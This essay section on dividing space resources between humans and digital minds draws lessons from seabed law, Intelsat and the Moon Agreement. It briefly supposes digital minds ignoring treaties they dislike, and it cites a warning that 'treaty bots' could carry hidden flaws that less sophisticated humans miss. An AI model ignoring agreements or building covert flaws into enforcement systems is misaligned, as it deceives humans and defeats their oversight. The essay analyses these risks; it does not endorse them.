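The claim about consent is true of the Moon Agreement and of Part XI as adopted in 1982. It is only partly true of the Authority since 1994, because China, Japan, Germany and most other states able to mine have joined. It is false of the ITU, to which every space power belongs. The history supports the narrower claim that capable states accept a common allocator when its terms demand little of them or when breaking its rules would hurt them too. Neither condition is likely to hold for a valuable asteroid, since whoever took it could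 profit greatly while ignoring everyone else.

Consent could also fail in a way that has no precedent in the seabed negotiations. If digital minds were the party best able to exploit space, they would resemble the United States in 1982 more than the developing countries of the time, because they could ignore a treaty whose terms they disliked. Humans would then need their agreement for practical as well as moral reasons.

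The treaty bodies delivered little. The lack of mines is probably due to the high cost of mining, so the unfinished rules for sharing resources are better evidence that common regimes struggle to allocate them.

Dividing space resources between humans and digital minds resembles the seabed problem in that the resources lie outside every state's territory, a few actors have the technology to reach them, and many of those with a claim do not. It is harder because companies could make digital minds in any number, and because people disagree about whether digital minds can have claims at all, while the seabed negotiators never had to settle whether a country's people could have them.

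Even if all of this is true, only part of the conclusion follows. No existing body could legitimately impose a permanent division on digital minds. The Authority's mandate covers seabed minerals, and its right to approve even their large-scale removal is doubtful. The UN space committee can only make recommendations, and its members are all states. But governments can promise one another to leave the asteroids alone for now without having authority over digital minds, because they would be restraining themselves and their own companies, which they have every right to do. The failure of older bodies also doesn't show that a new one would fail, since the cases are few and closely related.

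### Where the seabed is a poor guide

Developing countries helped write Part XI and could outvote the industrial states. Digital minds are not represented in any treaty negotiations, and most of those a treaty would affect do not exist yet. In this respect they resemble future generations. The 1970 Declaration left future generations out, and the Authority does not plan to save any mining revenue for them.

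States could also rewrite Part XI in 1994 because nobody had acted on it and almost every nodule was still on the sea floor. They may not get a second attempt at rules for settling other star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think a star system would be comparatively easy to defend, so whoever arrived first could keep it indefinitely. They calculate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. If a government launched one such probe and changed its mind a year later, a radio message would need 99 years to catch up with it, assuming the probe kept going.

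Technology could also change faster than it did during the seabed negotiations. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They call the start of this process an "intelligence explosion" and consider it more likely than not this century. Their forecast is contested. States took 21 years to agree on acceptable seabed terms, and if technology moved ten times as fast as it does now, the same period would contain 210 years of change at the present rate.

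The stakes are also far larger than a mining royalty. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that one country or company could take enough of the Solar System's resources to dominate all the others without fighting them or even making them poorer. They compare this to Russia, whose territory grew fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours.

Abundance might make agreement easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that 80 per cent of an enormous pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. This is right for anyone who, like most people, gains less from each extra unit as they grow richer. For a super-beneficiary whose well-being rises in step with its resources, the two options have the same expected value. A government that wants power over its rivals may not want the deal either, because power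 depends on relative shares. Governments thought the seabed held an almost inexhaustible supply of metal, but they still argued for years about who would control the mining. Abundance should therefore help more with agreeing to guarantee everyone a good living than with agreeing on who is in charge.

### Delay and consensus

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments restrict large-scale use of space resources through a ban, a requirement for UN approval or a widely shared norm. The restriction could be temporary, and it could take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has grown to 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. A similar delay for missions to other stars would give people time to work out better rules with the help of advanced AI.

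A numerical trigger is more definite than the one in the Moon Agreement, but someone still has to define the space economy. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that it could exceed $1 trillion by 2040. That would be close to 1 per cent of today's world economy, and most of it could come from satellites, so the restriction might start before anyone had mined anything. A trigger that counted only mining might come too late. An industry that doubled every year would grow from 1 per cent of the Earth's present economy to 100 per cent in under seven years, less time than states took to negotiate UNCLOS.

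Seabed mining has in effect been delayed for thirty years. The Authority's members have not finished the sharing rules in that time, and the United States is now preparing to license mining on its own. A delay is useful if it binds whoever is closest to mining and if somebody works on the rules in the meantime.

How much a delay matters depends on whose interests count. 80,000 Hours quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that galaxies last billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Reducing the risk of a bad outcome should therefore matter more than arriving early. Someone alive today who could have used the energy might reasonably weigh the delay differently.

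MacAskill and Moorhouse propose requiring a high degree of international consensus to launch missions beyond the Solar System. They think states might accept such a clause without objection, because the subject gets little attention in space law. 80,000 Hours adds that governments discount the distant future heavily, so a concession about other stars lets them look cooperative while giving up little they value.

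The 1970s fit this theory. No state voted against the common heritage principle or the text of the Moon Agreement, yet most of the capable states later refused to bind themselves. A clause about other stars might prove just as weak once somebody was ready to leave for them. Strict consensus would also let a single government block any mission, even one that almost everyone else wanted, just as one government can now block the Authority's regulations.

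Because nobody could recall a fast probe, the agreement would have to be in force before every launch. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that each probe carry a superintelligent AI to enforce basic rules at its destination, because no one on Earth could punish a violation afterwards. People might have to delay the launches until they had settled the enforcer's rules. But installing an enforcer that nobody can challenge would also be a permanent decision, and the enforcer might be a digital mind with claims of its own. 80,000 Hours suggests, more modestly, that uncrewed missions should be able to respond to messages from Earth.

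### Commitments that expire

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, makes the fullest case for letting laws and institutions expire. He proposes that major new ones should lapse unless governments reauthorise them after a set period, such as 20 years. He thinks this especially suits AI rights and space resources, because nobody yet knows enough to settle either permanently. The period could also be measured in computation instead of time. To a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human, 20 calendar years would feel like 20,000.

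Letting a rule expire is risky because those it restrained may benefit. If a ban on seizing asteroids expired, anyone able to take them probably could, and would have a strong reason to oppose renewal. In a smaller example, the revenue-sharing tax in the American seabed law of 1980 lapsed, but the law's permission to mine did not. A share reserved for digital minds would be at similar risk if only humans could vote to renew it. It would be safer to keep the old rule in force until the parties agreed on a new one, although anyone who liked the old rule would then have a reason to stall.

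In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How to allocate space rights?* (2024), Rebecca Lowe instead proposes time-limited rights to plots in space. People would compete for them by paying rent, with partial rebates for uses that, for instance, help to reduce poverty. Digital minds could bid when a plot became available again, if the law let them own property and they had money. This works for a good solar panel site but less well for ice, because an earlier holder might have used it all.

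### Intelsat and the Moon Agreement

MacAskill's example of a successful temporary commitment is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar describe its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) and propose it as a model for an international project to build AI as capable as humans.

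The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. Votes were based on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent at the start. Its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American vote plus another 12.5 per cent, which required support from at least some Europeans. For certain decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

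Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. Negotiations on permanent terms began that year, and the terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and ended the management of the system by COMSAT, an American company.

The United States agreed to this in advance because it wanted a quick success in the space race and control over the early technical choices. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would get better terms later. The Moon Agreement also postponed its hardest question, but in very different circumstances.

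| | Intelsat's interim agreements | Moon Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leading power | A founder, with a majority of the votes | Never joined |
| Rules in the meantime | Votes, investment and contracts | No ownership of resources in place; no system for allocating them |
| Benefits in the meantime | Satellite service, returns on investment, technical information | None from resources |
| Start of talks on permanent terms | The United States had to convene them | When exploitation is about to become feasible, with nobody named to decide |
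| Outcome | Permanent terms after nine years | No regime |

Postponing terms can therefore work when members already share something valuable and someone has a duty to reopen the terms. A treaty on space resources would have neither advantage until a working industry existed, unless states began with something small and useful, such as a shared power station or asteroid survey.

Intelsat is a less encouraging precedent for parties who are absent at the start. The United States chose not to negotiate with developing countries or through the UN, partly because it expected developing countries to want one vote per country. They joined later and benefited from rules against charging them more than rich countries. But governments privatised Intelsat in 2001, after rich countries had lost interest in supporting it. Digital minds would begin in a weaker position than those developing countries.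 Humans might expect to lose their lead over digital minds, as the United States expected to lose its lead over Europe, but no digital minds are present to demand a promise of renegotiation.

### A trustee for unrepresented minds

A trustee could hold resources for digital minds that do not exist yet, or speak for those without legal standing. The Authority is the trustee for the seabed, but the states that control it also have rival claims to the resources, and ordinary beneficiaries cannot take it to court. The Authority's secretariat acts for the Enterprise but has had no money to use the reserved areas.

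If governments appointed a trustee for digital minds, the trustee would answer to the humans it was supposed to bargain with. AI companies might also offer to speak for the minds they had made, much as a mining executive once addressed the Council of the International Seabed Authority from Nauru's seat. The trustee would need its own money, a right to sue, and a test for deciding when digital minds could represent themselves and take over its role.

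A trustee for digital minds would also have trouble finding out what they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers have a motive to train AIs to prefer servitude or to deny being sentient. They suggest requiring that sentient digital minds be able to express their interests freely and accurately, and to refuse tasks for good reasons. Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving saved copies of early AIs so that people could compensate them later. A trustee could store these copies cheaply, even before anyone knew whether the AIs were owed anything.

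### A reserved share

Under the seabed rules for nodules, a company surveys two comparable sites and gives one up. This is one of the more successful parts of the seabed regime, since it has at least produced reserved areas. A space version might let a company mine one asteroid only if it left a comparable one for digital minds. The reserved asteroid would remain available for as long as necessary, whereas a government could spend money set aside in a fund.

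But developing countries needed foreign partners to use their reserved areas. An AI company could exploit the same weakness by creating a digital mind, having it claim the reserved asteroid, and keeping the profit. Preventing this would require a stricter test of who controls the claimant than the Authority has applied. A reserve also gives no protection against those who reject the rules, as the mining applications made outside UNCLOS show.

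The size of the reserve is also hard to choose. Half would be far too much if digital minds never existed, but far too little under the compromise that Shulman and Bostrom favour, which gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent. If digital minds became the stronger party, humans might need a reserve instead, starting with the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### Rules agreed before anyone knows who will gain

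People are more likely to choose fair rules when they do not know whom the rules will favour. The philosopher John Rawls called this choosing behind a "veil of ignorance". The seabed negotiators started before anyone had a mine, but they could already tell which rules would favour them. The United States knew that its companies would be among the first to mine, Zambia knew that it exported copper, and coastal states knew which parts of the seabed lay next to them. Having a mining company divide a seabed area into two sites works better, because the company does not know which one it will get.

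MacAskill and Moorhouse want rival countries to make agreements while they are still uncertain who will lead in AI. The United States and China could each promise that, if it developed superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to offer this. The idea is difficult to extend to humans and digital minds, because everyone now negotiating knows that they are human. A person who hopes to live on as an emulation has some interest in terms that are fair to both sides, but few negotiators are likely to see themselves that way.

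The promise would also have to last after the uncertainty had gone. The United States voted for the common heritage principle in 1970 and rejected the detailed terms in 1982. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AIs that would enforce an agreement. The parties could build them together, or one party could design them and the other inspect them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a less sophisticated party might miss a hidden flaw in a jointly built bot. In a treaty with advanced digital minds, that party would probably be the humans. It is also hard to make a promise both unbreakable and temporary, although the parties could bind themselves to renegotiate.

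### The case against settling terms early

People may later have better ideas about what the terms should be. The 1982 seabed text included a production ceiling calculated from nickel consumption, which fortunately nobody made permanent. Rules for digital minds written today would rest on guesses about whether they are conscious, how many there will be and what they need. 80,000 Hours accepts this objection to making space law now, but thinks it counts much less against cautious research. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. But they do want states to add to the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over resources.

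Early rules might also have no lasting effect. 80,000 Hours thinks advanced AI may well arrive before widespread space settlement, because settlement probably depends on the automation that such AI would bring. By then the governments that signed a treaty might have lost power or found new reasons to ignore it. Carson Ezell, who works on space governance, agrees that specific regulations made before human-level AI might not matter much. He still expects some parts of the framework to survive, and wants to develop ways to coordinate that could work on a much larger scale.

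Past rules have lasted for very different lengths of time. The Outer Space Treaty has kept its text for nearly sixty years, while states rewrote Part XI after twelve. Congress's seabed law was supposed to be temporary, but mining applications in 2026 still rely on it. 80,000 Hours points to the US Constitution, which has survived while the population grew more than a hundredfold. Humans held power under all of these rules, so their survival is weak evidence about a world in which digital minds might hold it.

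MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some opportunities will close before advanced AI can help. Treaties take years to negotiate, and decisions about asteroid mining could set precedents for much larger claims. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests getting states to agree that the Outer Space Treaty forbids "seizers keepers", or designing a replacement in case the present regime breaks down. The signatories of the Artemis Accords accept some extraction, so they would first have to agree on how much a company could take before it counted as seizure.

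The objections to early rules are strong against fixing shares for digital minds but weaker against a temporary promise not to seize space resources. States could make such a promise without knowing what digital minds will be like, and could drop it if it proved a mistake. The promise could still fail after advanced AI arrives, if those in power then would gain more by breaking it than by keeping it. A treaty on asteroids would need a deterrent as reliable as the radio interference that keeps satellite operators within the ITU's rules.
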